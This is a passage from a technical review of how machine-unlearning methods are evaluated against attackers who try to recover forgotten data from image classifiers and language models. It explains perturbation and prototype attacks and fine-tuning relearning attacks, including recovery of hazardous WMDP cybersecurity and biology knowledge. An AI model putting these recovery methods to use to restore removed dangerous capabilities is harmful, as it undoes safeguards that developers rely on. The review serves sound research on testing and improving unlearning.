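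Newatia and colleagues try to avoid this with a method called RELOAD. At the end of training, the operator saves the gradient of the model's total error on the full training set, $\nabla L(D)$. This is a list with one number for each parameter. When someone requests deletion, the operator can delete their data immediately and compute the same gradient on the retain set. Because the total error is a sum over examples, subtraction gives the gradient for the missing data:

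$$\nabla L(D_f) = \nabla L(D) - \nabla L(D_r)$$

RELOAD then takes one step of gradient ascent in this direction. It can't take a second step this way, because the saved gradient describes the model only as it was before the first. One step isn't enough, so RELOAD next looks for the parameters most closely tied to the forgotten data. It gives each parameter $\theta_k$ a score,

$$KV_k = \frac{|\nabla_k L(D) - \nabla_k L(D_r)| + \epsilon}{|\nabla_k L(D)| + \epsilon}$$

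where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A low score means that the forgotten data has little remaining pull on the parameter compared with the whole dataset. Newatia and colleagues take this as a sign that training has already fitted the parameter to that data. RELOAD resets the lowest-scoring parameters to fresh starting values and trains the model on the retain set to repair the damage. In a test on house numbers, the model still favoured "8", the digit it was supposed to forget, after the ascent step. It stopped only after the reset.

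The main image experiment removed a random 10% of the training examples from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared each unlearned model's accuracy on those examples with a retrained model's. The gap was 0.30 percentage points for RELOAD, compared with 13.14 for SalUn and 18.77 for gradient ascent, both of which use the forget set. When the forgotten data was 100 examples from a single class, RELOAD's gap grew to 3.44 points, still well below SalUn's 12.08. So at least on these images, RELOAD matched the retrained model's accuracy more closely without the forget set than the other methods did with it.

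RELOAD had more difficulty with language models. On TOFU, it forgot 1% of the authors and slightly improved the model's general performance. A test comparing the unlearned model's outputs with a retrained model's gave a p-value of 0.40, so it didn't detect a difference. (For the original model, the p-value was 0.003.) Some competing methods scored higher on this test. With 5% or 10% of the authors to forget, RELOAD forgot them but couldn't restore the model's usefulness. Newatia and colleagues blame their limited computing budget, which allowed at most 195 retained examples for the repair.

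RELOAD also requires the operator to protect the saved gradient, which is about as large as the model and contains information about everyone in the training set. Newatia and colleagues argue that it would be difficult to reconstruct people's data from this gradient, since known attacks usually require the number of examples that went into it and mostly produce unrecognisable images. But if only one person has requested deletion, an intruder who stole the original model, the saved gradient and the retain set could do the same subtraction and get the gradient for that person's records alone. That gradient should be easier to reconstruct data from than a sum over the whole dataset. A threat model for RELOAD should therefore include theft of the saved gradient, even though the operator no longer stores the forgotten records.

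### Does an attacker who has the data have anything to gain?

If one of these checks succeeds and the attacker can get exact forgotten samples, there is still something left to protect unless his goal was to learn what the samples contain.

An attack can still serve a purpose when the forgotten data is public or has leaked. All of the articles that Xue and colleagues studied were public, and they uncovered who had asked Google to hide them. An attacker who has part of the forget set may want the rest. A publisher suing an AI company already has the novel and wants to show that the model can still reproduce it.

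An attacker may also want an ability that the data alone doesn't provide, such as recognising Ana in a new picture. Ha and colleagues found that a few samples can restore a forgotten class. They suggest that the attacker will often be the operator, which has the weights and could restore the ability after certifying that it was gone.

An attacker who has Ana's photographs could use them to teach some other model to recognise her, so the unlearned model is useful to the attacker only if it makes this easier. An experimenter can measure how much it helps by giving the same photographs to a retrained model. If both models learn to recognise her equally well from five photographs, the attack has revealed no residual knowledge, and the harm comes from the photographs. If the retrained model needs fifty, the unlearned model has kept some knowledge that lets the attacker succeed with 45 fewer.

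Singh and colleagues exclude exact forget data from their main threat model for JensUn because having it "changes the membership and privacy setting". Presumably they mean that an attacker who has the exact records has less left to discover about them. Their main relearning tests instead use general-knowledge questions and the retain set, which they consider more realistic. In a harder additional test, they gave the attacker part of the forget set, and the attacker recovered little beyond that part.

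This choice makes sense for private records that exist only on the operator's servers, but it fits the researchers' own benchmark less well. The forgotten facts there are public history, which the researchers checked against Wikipedia and other public sources, and the forget set comes with the code. The retain set is no easier to get, since it is part of the same dataset. When a model has forgotten public facts, the threat model should assume the attacker has those facts and cover whether the unlearned model helps the attacker use them.

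## Testing image models against an attacker who holds forgotten samples

An attacker who holds pictures that an image classifier was made to forget may want the classifier to recognise them again, or to recognise new pictures of the same person or object. Xuan and Li attempt this by altering the pictures, and Ha and colleagues by altering the model. Either attack can also succeed against a model that retains no information about the forgotten pictures, so the results mean little unless the same attack is also run on a model retrained without them.

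### Altering a picture until the model recognises it

Xuan and Li's benchmark, RUB, uses a method they call the Unlearning Mapping Attack. Let $f$ be the original model, $f_u$ the unlearned model and $x$ a forgotten picture. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the unlearned model respond to the picture as the original model did:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(f_u(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

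Here $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. For classifiers, Xuan and Li use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both models give every class the same probability. The limit $\epsilon$ caps the change to each colour value in the picture. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, $\epsilon = 8/255$ allows a change of up to 8.

The attacker adds random noise to the picture and feeds the result to the unlearned model. He then uses the gradient of $D$ to move every colour value a small step to bring the two outputs closer together, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. When Xuan and Li varied the settings, more steps generally made the attack more successful, and a step size of about 1/255 worked best.

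In their main experiment, Xuan and Li used five unlearning methods to make ResNet-50 classifiers forget 10% of their classes: one in CIFAR-10, ten in CIFAR-100 and 20 in Tiny-ImageNet. Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set alone, and ℓ1-sparse unlearning also pushes many weights to zero. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the forgotten data. Random labelling trains the model to give the forgotten pictures wrong labels, and SalUn does the same while changing only the weights that matter most for those pictures. The table gives each model's accuracy on the forgotten pictures before and after the attack at 8/255.

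| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 20.55% → 99.96% | 0.48% → 99.28% | 79.01% → 99.99% |
| ℓ1-sparse | 0% → 98.30% | 1.30% → 99.77% | 45.99% → 99.99% |
| Influence unlearning | 8.76% → 99.12% | 53.37% → 99.93% | 94.44% → 99.99% |
| Random labelling | 0% → 5.82% | 3.20% → 51.53% | 2.09% → 99.78% |
| SalUn | 0% → 7.13% | 4.13% → 61.57% | 5.95% → 99.98% |

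Before the attack, the ℓ1-sparse model on CIFAR-10 looks like the retrained one, since both get every forgotten picture wrong. Random labelling and SalUn resist the attack much better on CIFAR-10, perhaps because they train the model directly against the forgotten label, but they fail almost completely on Tiny-ImageNet. Results also vary between runs, and SalUn's 7.13% on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 9.59 points, so a developer who tests only one unlearned model could easily get a reassuring result by luck.

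### What the comparison with a retrained model rules out

Small, carefully chosen changes to the input can push ordinary classifiers towards almost any label. If that explains the table, the 99.96% figure doesn't show whether the model still remembers the forgotten samples.

The retrained model's results are a partial answer, because it stays at 0% on all three datasets even when Xuan and Li double the limit to 16/255. The attack therefore can't make every classifier produce the forgotten label.

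But this control is less informative when the developer removes a whole class. In CIFAR-10, the forgotten class is aeroplanes. If the retrained model keeps an output for aeroplanes, it learns to keep that output low for every training picture, because none of them shows an aeroplane. The attack may then fail only because the model has learned not to predict that label. The rest of the network could still be good at telling aeroplanes from other things. As evidence of this, Ha and colleagues used five pictures and a new set of weights for the class to get a retrained CIFAR-10 model to recognise 58.70% of a class it had never seen.

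The comparison shows that the aeroplane label still works after fine-tuning but not after retraining. This isn't evidence that the fine-tuned model retains anything about the particular pictures. An experimenter could check by running the same search on pictures of trucks, with "aeroplane" as the target. If the search gets trucks labelled "aeroplane" as easily as it does the forgotten aeroplanes, the attack has shown little more than that the label still works.

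When the developer removes individual pictures but keeps the rest of their class, the objection is right. Xuan and Li's retrained CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.78% of the forgotten pictures before the attack, because it has trained on plenty of similar ones, and 99.98% after it. The SalUn model goes from 93.48% to 100%, and on Tiny-ImageNet the retrained model goes from 60.17% to 99.97%. The retrained model never trained on these pictures and can't be remembering them, so it makes more sense to conclude that the attack doesn't measure forgetting in this setting than to conclude, as Xuan and Li do, that even retraining "lacks sufficient robustness".

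RUB also covers models that generate images, but without a retrained model for comparison, because retraining would take too much compute. One experiment used models that fill in the missing parts of a picture. After unlearning with I2I, the output for forgotten classes differed from the original model's by about 7.6 levels per colour value on average. The attack reduced this difference to 0.3. In another experiment, an image generator that had unlearned parachutes with SalUn produced them for 8% of the prompts before the attack and 88% after the attacker optimised the wording.

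Both results show that an attacker can make the unlearned model produce the forgotten content, but they can't show how much of it a model trained without that content would also produce under an equally intensive search. In the fill-in experiment, the attacker also needs the original model's output as his target, so he already has the picture he is trying to get.

### Measuring residual knowledge as a ratio

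Hsu and colleagues include the retrained model in their measurement. They illustrate the danger with a payment system that recognises palms or faces. After someone opts out, an attacker finds a slightly altered picture of that person that the system still accepts.

Take a forgotten picture $x$ with the correct label $y$, and make many random copies $x'$ that each differ from it by at most $\tau$. Show the same copies to the unlearned model $m$ and a retrained model $a$. The residual knowledge around the picture is

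$$r_\tau(x,y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]}$$

A ratio above 1 means the unlearned model recognises the altered copies more often than the retrained model does. Hsu and colleagues average the ratios over the whole forget set.

Suppose the forget set has two photographs, and we make 100 noisy copies of each. The unlearned model recognises 90 copies of the first photograph and the retrained model recognises 60, so the ratio is 1.5. For the second photograph the counts are 40 and 80, so the ratio is 0.5. The average ratio is 1, which suggests perfect unlearning even though the models behave differently on both photographs. Hsu and colleagues say that a ratio of 1 can occur only if the two models are the same, but this example contradicts that. Anyone using the measure should therefore check individual photographs as well as the average.

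The ratio is also undefined if the retrained model never gives the correct label, because the denominator is then zero. This tends to happen when the developer removes a whole class, so the measure works better for removing individual pictures.

Hsu and colleagues' main experiments do remove individual pictures. On CIFAR-10, the forget set was 2,000 of the 4,000 aeroplanes used for training, and they compared eight existing unlearning methods using 100 noisy copies of each forgotten picture. Two methods that trained only on the retain set left the ratio nearly as high as in the original model. Plain gradient ascent made the model forget too much, which pushed the ratio below 1 even without noise. That model got 61% of the forgotten pictures wrong, compared with 9% for the retrained model.

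They also measured the share of forgotten pictures with a ratio above 1. For noisy gradient descent, which fine-tunes on the retain set while adding random noise to each update, the share was zero on unaltered pictures. Once the pictures were perturbed, it peaked at 9.30%, and it was 7.10% at a perturbation norm of 0.028 and 6.95% at 0.031. With a different method on a smaller, five-class dataset, the share reached 48%.

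At the highest noise level, the unlearned CIFAR-10 model recognised only 9% of the noisy copies, while the retrained model recognised 73%. So the unlearned model had become much worse at recognising forgotten aeroplanes in general, and the 7% of pictures on which it beat the retrained model are exceptions. Exceptions matter for privacy, since each one could be somebody's face. But if two models were retrained from different random starting weights, one would also beat the other on some pictures, quite possibly on more than 7% of them. Hsu and colleagues set the retrained model's own ratio to 1 by definition, which amounts to comparing it with itself. A second retrained model would be a better control, because it would show how often a ratio above 1 arises by chance.

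The five-class result is more convincing. At the highest noise level, the unlearned model recognised 79% of the noisy copies and the retrained model only 69%, so the difference wasn't limited to a few pictures.

### Is disagreement inevitable?

Hsu and colleagues also argue mathematically that some disagreement between the two models is unavoidable, even with the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee. They treat pictures as points on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and assume that the two models agree on at most half of the sphere's surface. Their theorem says that, with probability at least

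$$\frac{2\delta}{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}\left\{1 - O\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\,\exp\!\left(-2\varepsilon - \frac{d-1}{2}\tau^2\right)\right]\right\}$$

the models either disagree about a given picture or disagree about some altered version of it within distance $\tau$.

The argument relies on the fact that if a region covers half of a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every other point on the sphere is close to it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. On a sphere with that many dimensions, widening such a region by 0.03 makes it cover at least 84% of the surface, and widening it by 0.1 makes it cover practically everything. So if the models disagree on half of all possible inputs, almost any picture is close to an input on which they disagree.

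The theorem depends heavily on this assumption. Hsu and colleagues say it is easy to satisfy when there are more than two classes, and it may well hold for the random noise that makes up most of the sphere. But real pictures are a tiny part of the sphere, and two good classifiers agree on most of them. The theorem also covers any disagreement, including cases where the retrained model is right and the unlearned one is wrong, which wouldn't be residual knowledge.

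"Inevitable" is also a strong word for the probability in the formula. The first factor is about 2% when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, and zero when $\delta = 0$.

The proof also has a gap. It starts from the standard result that two models with this guarantee differ sharply in likelihood with probability at most $2\delta/(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$, but then treats this upper bound as the actual probability. Exact unlearning is a counterexample, because it satisfies the guarantee for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ even though the likelihoods never differ. The evidence for residual knowledge therefore has to come from the experiments.

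### RURK: training against altered copies

Hsu and colleagues' defence, RURK, continues training the original model with the objective

$$L = \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\ell(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\kappa(x,y)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's error on a picture and $\kappa$ is its average error on altered copies of a forgotten picture. Minimising $L$ keeps the error low on the retain set and raises it around each forgotten picture. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

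Ideally, the altered copies would be ones the model still recognises, but searching for them at every step is slow. In the main experiments, Hsu and colleagues used one random noisy copy per picture, so RURK needs about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. A search with several copies multiplies the compute needed for that part of the training.

On CIFAR-10, the RURK model's test accuracy was 92.60%, compared with 93.30% for the retrained model and 94.76% for the original. Its average gap from the retrained model across four standard measures was 2.65 points, the smallest of the methods tested, but the next best method, which also raises the error on forgotten pictures, was close at 2.71.

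A bigger problem is that RURK suppresses recognition too much. At the highest noise level, the RURK model got 62% of the noisy forgotten pictures wrong, while the retrained model got 27% wrong. It disagreed with the retrained model on 53% of these pictures, twice as often as the original model did. The developer has no retrained model to compare against during unlearning, so they can only reduce recognition without knowing where to stop. An attacker who notices that a classifier is unusually bad at noisy versions of one aeroplane picture might guess that the picture was in the forget set.

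Protecting a wider area around each picture also weakens the formal guarantee. It makes the training objective less smooth, and Hsu and colleagues show that this increases the guaranteed $\varepsilon$, so the model may be easier to tell apart from a retrained one.

### Rebuilding a class from a few pictures

Ha and colleagues' Prototypical Relearning Attack changes the model's last layer and leaves the images unchanged. An image classifier usually works in two stages. The feature extractor $\phi$ turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer gives each class $c$ a score, $w_c^\top\phi(x) + b_c$. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

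Many unlearning methods mainly change the model's output scores. The model no longer gives forgotten images the right label, but their features still form a tight cluster, separate from the other classes. *DECAF* (2026) reports the same pattern in many of the methods it examines.

The attack exploits this cluster. The attacker runs $k$ forgotten pictures through the feature extractor and averages the results to get a prototype:

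$$p_c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi(x_i)$$

He then replaces the unlearned weights for that class, $w_c^{(u)}$ and $b_c^{(u)}$, with

$$w_c^{*} = \alpha\,\frac{p_c}{\|p_c\|} + (1-\alpha)\,w_c^{(u)}, \qquad b_c^{*} = (1-\alpha)\,b_c^{(u)}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the new weights come entirely from the prototype, and a picture scores highly for the class if its features point in the same direction as the prototype. Smaller values of $\alpha$ keep part of the unlearned weights. The attack needs only a few passes through the network and some arithmetic, with no training.

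Ha and colleagues chose $\alpha$ so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most one percentage point, reasoning that the model's owner wouldn't notice. This limit makes sense for an insider who tampers with a deployed model, but someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need to hide the change and can use whatever value works best.

Either way, the attacker needs access to the model's weights to read the features and overwrite part of the last layer. Ha and colleagues leave for future work the case of an attacker with less access. If a service returned the features of each uploaded picture, a customer could compute a prototype and compare new pictures with it. A service that returns only a label or a score gives the customer no direct way to do this.

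The attack's data requirements are less strict. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker has only five exact samples from a class of several thousand, which is grey-box access to the rest. The formula doesn't require those five to come from the forget set, so other pictures of the same person might work nearly as well.

Here is how a ResNet-18 did on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, averaged over three runs.

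| Model | Before the attack | After, with five pictures | Difference from retrained model after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Expand | 0% | 99.98% | +41.28 points |
| SalUn | 0% | 95.34% | +36.64 points |
| DELETE | 0% | 83.84% | +25.14 points |
| UNSC | 0% | 71.10% | +12.40 points |
| Retrained model | 0% | 58.70% | – |
| Fisher | 0.12% | 23.92% | −34.78 points |

Ha and colleagues report that the attack can work even with a single picture. That makes sense if the cluster is tight, because any one picture is then close to the average.

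### Memory or few-shot learning?

The averaging step comes from prototypical networks, a 2017 method for few-shot learning (teaching a model a new class from a handful of examples). It works because features learned from some classes are often useful for others. A model trained on birds and ships may already have most of the features needed to recognise aeroplanes.

So a high score after the attack isn't evidence of memory by itself. The retrained model went from 0% to 58.70% with no memory of the class, and its score depends heavily on the setting. On CIFAR-10 it was only 14.00% with a small vision transformer, a different type of network. On CASIA-WebFace, a face dataset from which the models had to forget 500 people, it was 78.90%. An evaluator who knew only that a company's model recognised 79% of its deleted customers' photographs after the attack might wrongly accuse the company of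 failing to remove them.

On the faces, the model unlearned with DELETE recovered only 25.47%, far less than the retrained model. By this test it had no residual knowledge, but its accuracy on the people it was supposed to keep recognizing had also dropped, from about 99% to 87%.

Other researchers have found the same effect with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's features using labelled examples. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that a probe can reach substantial accuracy even on a model that has never seen the forgotten class, because features transfer between classes. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) measures this for one CIFAR-10 class. The probe's accuracy on that class was 98.2% for the original model and 45.1% for a model retrained without the class. For four unlearned models that had essentially no accuracy on the class themselves, the probe reached between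 70.24% and 83.38%. Only the excess over 45.1%, roughly 25 to 38 points, can count as residual knowledge.

Even the excess might come from the unlearned model having better features than the retrained one, for example because it trained for longer. An experimenter could check this with a class that neither model has seen. Suppose five pictures of the forgotten class give 95% accuracy with the unlearned model and 59% with the retrained one. If five pictures of tractors, which are new to both models, give about 60% with each, the advantage is specific to the forgotten class and memory is the best explanation. If the unlearned model also does much better on tractors, it is just better at learning from a few examples.

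The gap between SalUn and the retrained model also depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, Ha and colleagues' attack recovered 97.42% from SalUn and 58.70% from the retrained model, a gap of 39 points. With $\alpha = 0.6$, it recovered 76.18% and 2.24%, a gap of 74 points. The smaller value keeps part of each model's own weights for the class, and the retrained model's weights for that class were only trained to reject pictures, which is the dead label problem again. Setting $\alpha = 1$ is therefore fairer for testing what remains in the features.

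Another way to rule out few-shot learning is to give the attacker no forgotten pictures. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) retrains only the last layer on retained pictures and checks whether the forgotten class reappears. None of these pictures has the forgotten label, so the expected result is 0%, and anything higher would be hard to explain unless the model had retained information about the class. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) compares the prototype attack with one that uses only the released model and synthetic inputs. Recovering the class in such tests is stronger evidence that the model retained it than recovering it with five real pictures, but a failed attack is weaker evidence of forgetting because the attacker has less to work with.

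Ha and colleagues reject the retrained model as the standard for their purpose. They argue that many people who ask for unlearning want the model to stop recognising a person or producing some content, and that a retrained model that recognises 79% of the forgotten people after a trivial change hasn't achieved that. This goal is reasonable, but it differs from removing every trace of the data. The retrained model's score is the right benchmark for a developer's claim that the model has forgotten Ana's photographs, but a claim that nobody can use the model to recognise Ana requires a score close to zero, which even perfect retraining may not achieve.

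### Spotter: scattering the forgotten features

Ha and colleagues designed their defence, Spotter, for the more demanding goal. Its objective has three parts:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_u + (1-\lambda_1)L_o + \lambda_2 L_{sim}$$

The first part, $L_u$, removes the forgotten label and keeps the original model's relative probabilities for the other labels. If the original model gave a picture a 90% probability of being an aeroplane, 6% a bird and 4% a ship, Spotter trains the new model to output 60% bird and 40% ship. The second part, $L_o$, does the same for altered copies near the border with other classes, to limit the damage to retained pictures that resemble the forgotten ones. The third, $L_{sim}$, is the average similarity between the features of pairs of forgotten pictures. Reducing it spreads the features out, so that the average of a few no longer represents the rest.

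With $\lambda_2 = 1$, the attack recovered only 0.24% of the forgotten class on CIFAR-10 and 3.00% of the forgotten classes on CIFAR-100. On the faces it recovered 7.12%. Test accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes was 94.00%, almost the same as the original model's. Developers can also add Spotter to other methods. Ha and colleagues tested it with SalUn, repeating the attack 500 times for each number of pictures. The attack's best result was 0.76% with one picture and 2.26% with 100.

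Spotter needs the forget set and the original model during unlearning, but no retained data. It also needs careful tuning of $\lambda_2$, which controls the strength of scattering. Setting $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ gave little protection, as the attack still recovered 62.12% on CIFAR-10 and 88.32% on CIFAR-100. Stronger scattering reduced test accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes, from 94.19% at $\lambda_2 = 0$ to 93.36% at $\lambda_2 = 2$. Adding Spotter to UNSC on CIFAR-100 left 18.54% recoverable. The method works only for whole classes or identities and has no formal guarantee.

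Ha and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who adapts to the defence. Spotter makes the average of a few pictures useless, but the scattered features may still contain information about the class. An attacker with more pictures could train a flexible classifier that doesn't need the features to form a single cluster.

An unlearned model that scores far below the retrained model can also be a privacy problem. Suppose five photographs are enough to make a face-recognition model recognise people who never used the service, but not enough to make it recognise Ana. That failure suggests that the company made the model forget her.

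## Testing language models against an attacker who holds forgotten or related text

An attacker who has the weights of an unlearned language model can fine-tune it on text he chooses to try to make it relearn what it forgot. If the attack succeeds, what we can conclude about the model depends on what the text contained.

If the attacker uses the whole forget set, the model may learn the facts from that text. As with Ana's photographs, the only possible sign of residual knowledge in that case is that the unlearned model learns faster than a retrained one. An attacker with less of the forgotten text will find it harder to bring the facts back, but if he succeeds, that is better evidence that the model had kept them.

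Two groups developed such tests in 2024. Shengyuan Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on a small part of the forget set, or on public text about the same subject. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger measured only the recovery of facts the attacker didn't already have. The table orders the possible tests by how much the attacker holds.

| Text used for fine-tuning | Data access | What the evaluator tests | Another explanation for a high score |
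|---|---|---|---|
| The whole forget set | White-box | The same facts | The model learned them from the attacker |
| Part of the forget set | Grey-box | The other forgotten facts | The attacker's facts give the others away |
| Other text from the same distribution | Grey-box | The forgotten facts | The text repeats some of them |
| Related text | Grey-box | The forgotten facts | The text hints at the answers |
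| Unrelated text | Black-box | The forgotten facts | The model has only regained its fluency |

### Training on some forgotten facts and testing the others

The test in Deeb and Roger (2024), *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, is meant to distinguish removing information from making it harder to access. The evaluator splits the forget set into two parts, $T$ and $V$, and makes the model forget both. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on $T$, and the evaluator then asks it about $V$. The facts in one part must not help anyone guess those in the other. Pairs of names and birthdays meet this condition, since knowing one person's birthday doesn't help anyone guess another's.

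If the model can answer questions about $V$ after training only on $T$, it didn't get those answers from the attacker. But its score could also rise because fine-tuning taught it the format of the questions, or broke a habit of answering "I don't know", or made its guesses a little better. The evaluator therefore needs to fine-tune a retrained model on $T$ in exactly the same way. If $F(m,T)$ is the model $m$ after fine-tuning on $T$, the residual knowledge about $V$ is

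$$\text{acc}_V\big(F(m_u,T)\big)-\text{acc}_V\big(F(m_r,T)\big)$$

where $m_u$ is the unlearned model and $m_r$ the retrained one. For example, say both models start at 25% on four-option questions, which is what random guessing would give. After fine-tuning, the unlearned model gets 55% and the retrained model 35%. Only 20 of the 30 points that the unlearned model gained are then evidence of residual knowledge. An evaluator who forgot to fine-tune the retrained model would attribute all 30 to memory.

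This control is often missing because retraining a large language model takes so much compute. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) call the comparison typically impractical and add that researchers may not have the original training data. One way to avoid the problem is to test with invented facts. TOFU's fictitious authors enter the model through fine-tuning, so an evaluator can get a "retrained" model with little compute by fine-tuning the same starting model on the retained authors only. No comparably easy substitute exists for facts the model learned in pretraining, its original training, so the evaluator has to choose facts that nobody could guess.

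The test also needs a case where the right answer is known. Experimenters trained birthdays into some of a model's layers and then ran gradient ascent only on other layers, which should have left the information in place. According to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about Deeb and Roger's work, fine-tuning on some of the facts recovered information about the rest. This shows that the test can detect information that gradient ascent has hidden but not removed.

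A low score on $V$ is harder to interpret. The same post warns that the test would be much harder to apply to a model that resists fine-tuning, because the attacker's training might have failed while the facts are still in the model. An evaluator can check for this by running the same fine-tuning on a few newly invented facts. If the model doesn't learn those either, its low score on $V$ isn't evidence of forgetting.

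### When the attacker has most of the forget set

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the unlearning methods Deeb and Roger tested did badly, with recovery rates above 88%. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released model, with 80% of the forget set in $T$ and 20% in $V$.

The researchers started from two methods that change a model's internal activity. RMU pushes the activity on forgotten text towards a random target, and MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. Two additions, CIR and their own MCU, are meant to make the change last. Both steer the unlearning away from the directions in which the model's activity varies most. CIR does this by editing each weight update, and MCU by editing the objective. These are the results on the cybersecurity questions in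 WMDP, where the original model scored 57.6%.

| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on the 80% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.0 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 25.1 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 22.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 11.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 28.4 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 26.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
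| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |

WMDP's questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The attack restored about 91% of the original model's margin over chance when RMU was used alone, although unlearning had looked successful before the attack. On the biology questions, the attack restored somewhat less, about 64% of the margin, raising the RMU model's score from 26.7% to 49.8%, compared with the original model's 64.0%. The strongest combination in the table limited recovery on the cybersecurity questions to about 20% of the margin and scored 64.7% on a general-knowledge test, almost the same as the original model's 65.1%.

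Most of the improvement over plain MLP Breaking comes from CIR, which lowers the score after the attack from 55.8% to 37.2%. Adding MCU lowers it further to 31.6%, but MCU has little effect by itself.

The ranking also depends on whether the models are compared by the gap or by the final score. RMU with both additions has a smaller gap than MLP Breaking with CIR (11.6 points compared with 17.0), but only because it started higher. After the attack, it answers 43.3% of questions correctly, compared with 37.2% for the other model. The final score is the better measure of danger because it is the accuracy the attacker ends up with. Neither measure separates residual knowledge from better guessing, since the comparison has no retrained model that went through the same fine-tuning.

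By comparison, JensUn did well in the earlier test where Singh and colleagues gave the attacker part of the forget set. The lack of a retrained model as a control matters less here, because a control can only reduce the amount of recovery that counts as memory, and the attacker recovered hardly anything. A result like this raises the concern that the attack was too weak.

The two experiments differ in question format as well as unlearning method. Singh and colleagues ask for answers in the model's own words, while Xiao and colleagues use multiple-choice questions. A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it assigns the correct option a slightly higher probability than the others, so this format can detect traces of knowledge too weak to produce a written answer. JensUn's good result may therefore be partly due to how its developers measured it.

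### Pictures from the same distribution, labelled by the original model

An attacker may have no samples from the forget set but many similar ones. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) study this case in models that answer written questions about pictures. They made Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget three celebrities while retaining its knowledge of seven others, using 500 pictures of each person and reserving a fifth of the data for testing.

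Their in-distribution attack fine-tunes the unlearned model on data from the same distribution as the forget set, possibly including the forgotten samples. Their out-of-distribution attack uses a different dataset that is still related in meaning to the forgotten people. They conclude that many unlearning methods remain vulnerable and often hide the knowledge without fully removing it.

In both attacks, the original model supplies the answers for the fine-tuning, so the attacker needs access to that model or its saved answers, as well as the unlearned model's weights. Using these answers also makes it harder to conclude from the in-distribution attack that the unlearned model had retained the forgotten knowledge. When the original model labels a picture of a forgotten celebrity, the label usually contains the celebrity's name, so the fine-tuning teaches the unlearned model the name it was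 supposed to forget. A model that had never seen this person would also learn the name this way.

Lin and colleagues treat rapid recovery as the sign that unlearning was shallow, but judging whether recovery is rapid requires a baseline. Retraining Qwen without the three celebrities to get one isn't realistic. An evaluator could instead use people the researchers rejected. The researchers accepted a person only if the original model recognised more than 400 of their pictures, so the rejected people include some it couldn't name. The evaluator could teach the unlearned model three of those people with the same number of pictures. If the model learns the forgotten celebrities much faster, it has probably kept some information about them.

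### Related text, filler text and shared syntax

In one experiment, Hu and colleagues (2024) made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters written by GPT. The model then reproduced the passage. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of "benign relearning", in which fine-tuning on harmless-looking text restores forgotten content that the text doesn't contain. This can happen by accident, for instance when a customer fine-tunes a downloaded model for an ordinary purpose.

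BLUR, the benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues, tests how closely fine-tuning text must relate to a forgotten topic to bring back the lost knowledge. For each topic it supplies three sets of text, none of which contains the information needed to answer the test questions. For Harry Potter, the most relevant set describes Harry himself, the middle one is about wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant is 20 paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. According to Yoon and colleagues, BLUR found that more relevant text led to more recovery.

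Yoon and colleagues think this ordering may come from how BLUR ran the comparison. The three sets differ in size, and BLUR goes through each once, so a model trained on a larger set gets more updates. Recovery also goes up and down during training, so a score taken at a fixed point can miss the peak. They repeated the experiments with the same number of steps for every set, measured recovery after each step and kept the highest score. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared, and in the Harry Potter test the filler did about as well as the text about Harry.

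Equal budgets make the comparison fairer, but taking the highest score assumes that the attacker knows when to stop. An attacker without the answers can't easily tell which step was best.

The score used in these experiments, ROUGE-L, is also a problem. It counts how many words a model's answer shares, in order, with a reference answer (here, the original model's). Unlearning can leave a model producing nonsense, and almost any further training might restore ordinary sentences, which would share more words with the original answers whether or not they contained the forgotten fact. Singh and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with human judgments on 360 questions and found poor agreement. The surprising success of "Lorem ipsum" could therefore be partly due to restored fluency. Checking the answers for the forgotten fact would be a better test than putting a retrained model through the same fine-tuning,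 because a retrained model that was already fluent would have no fluency to regain.

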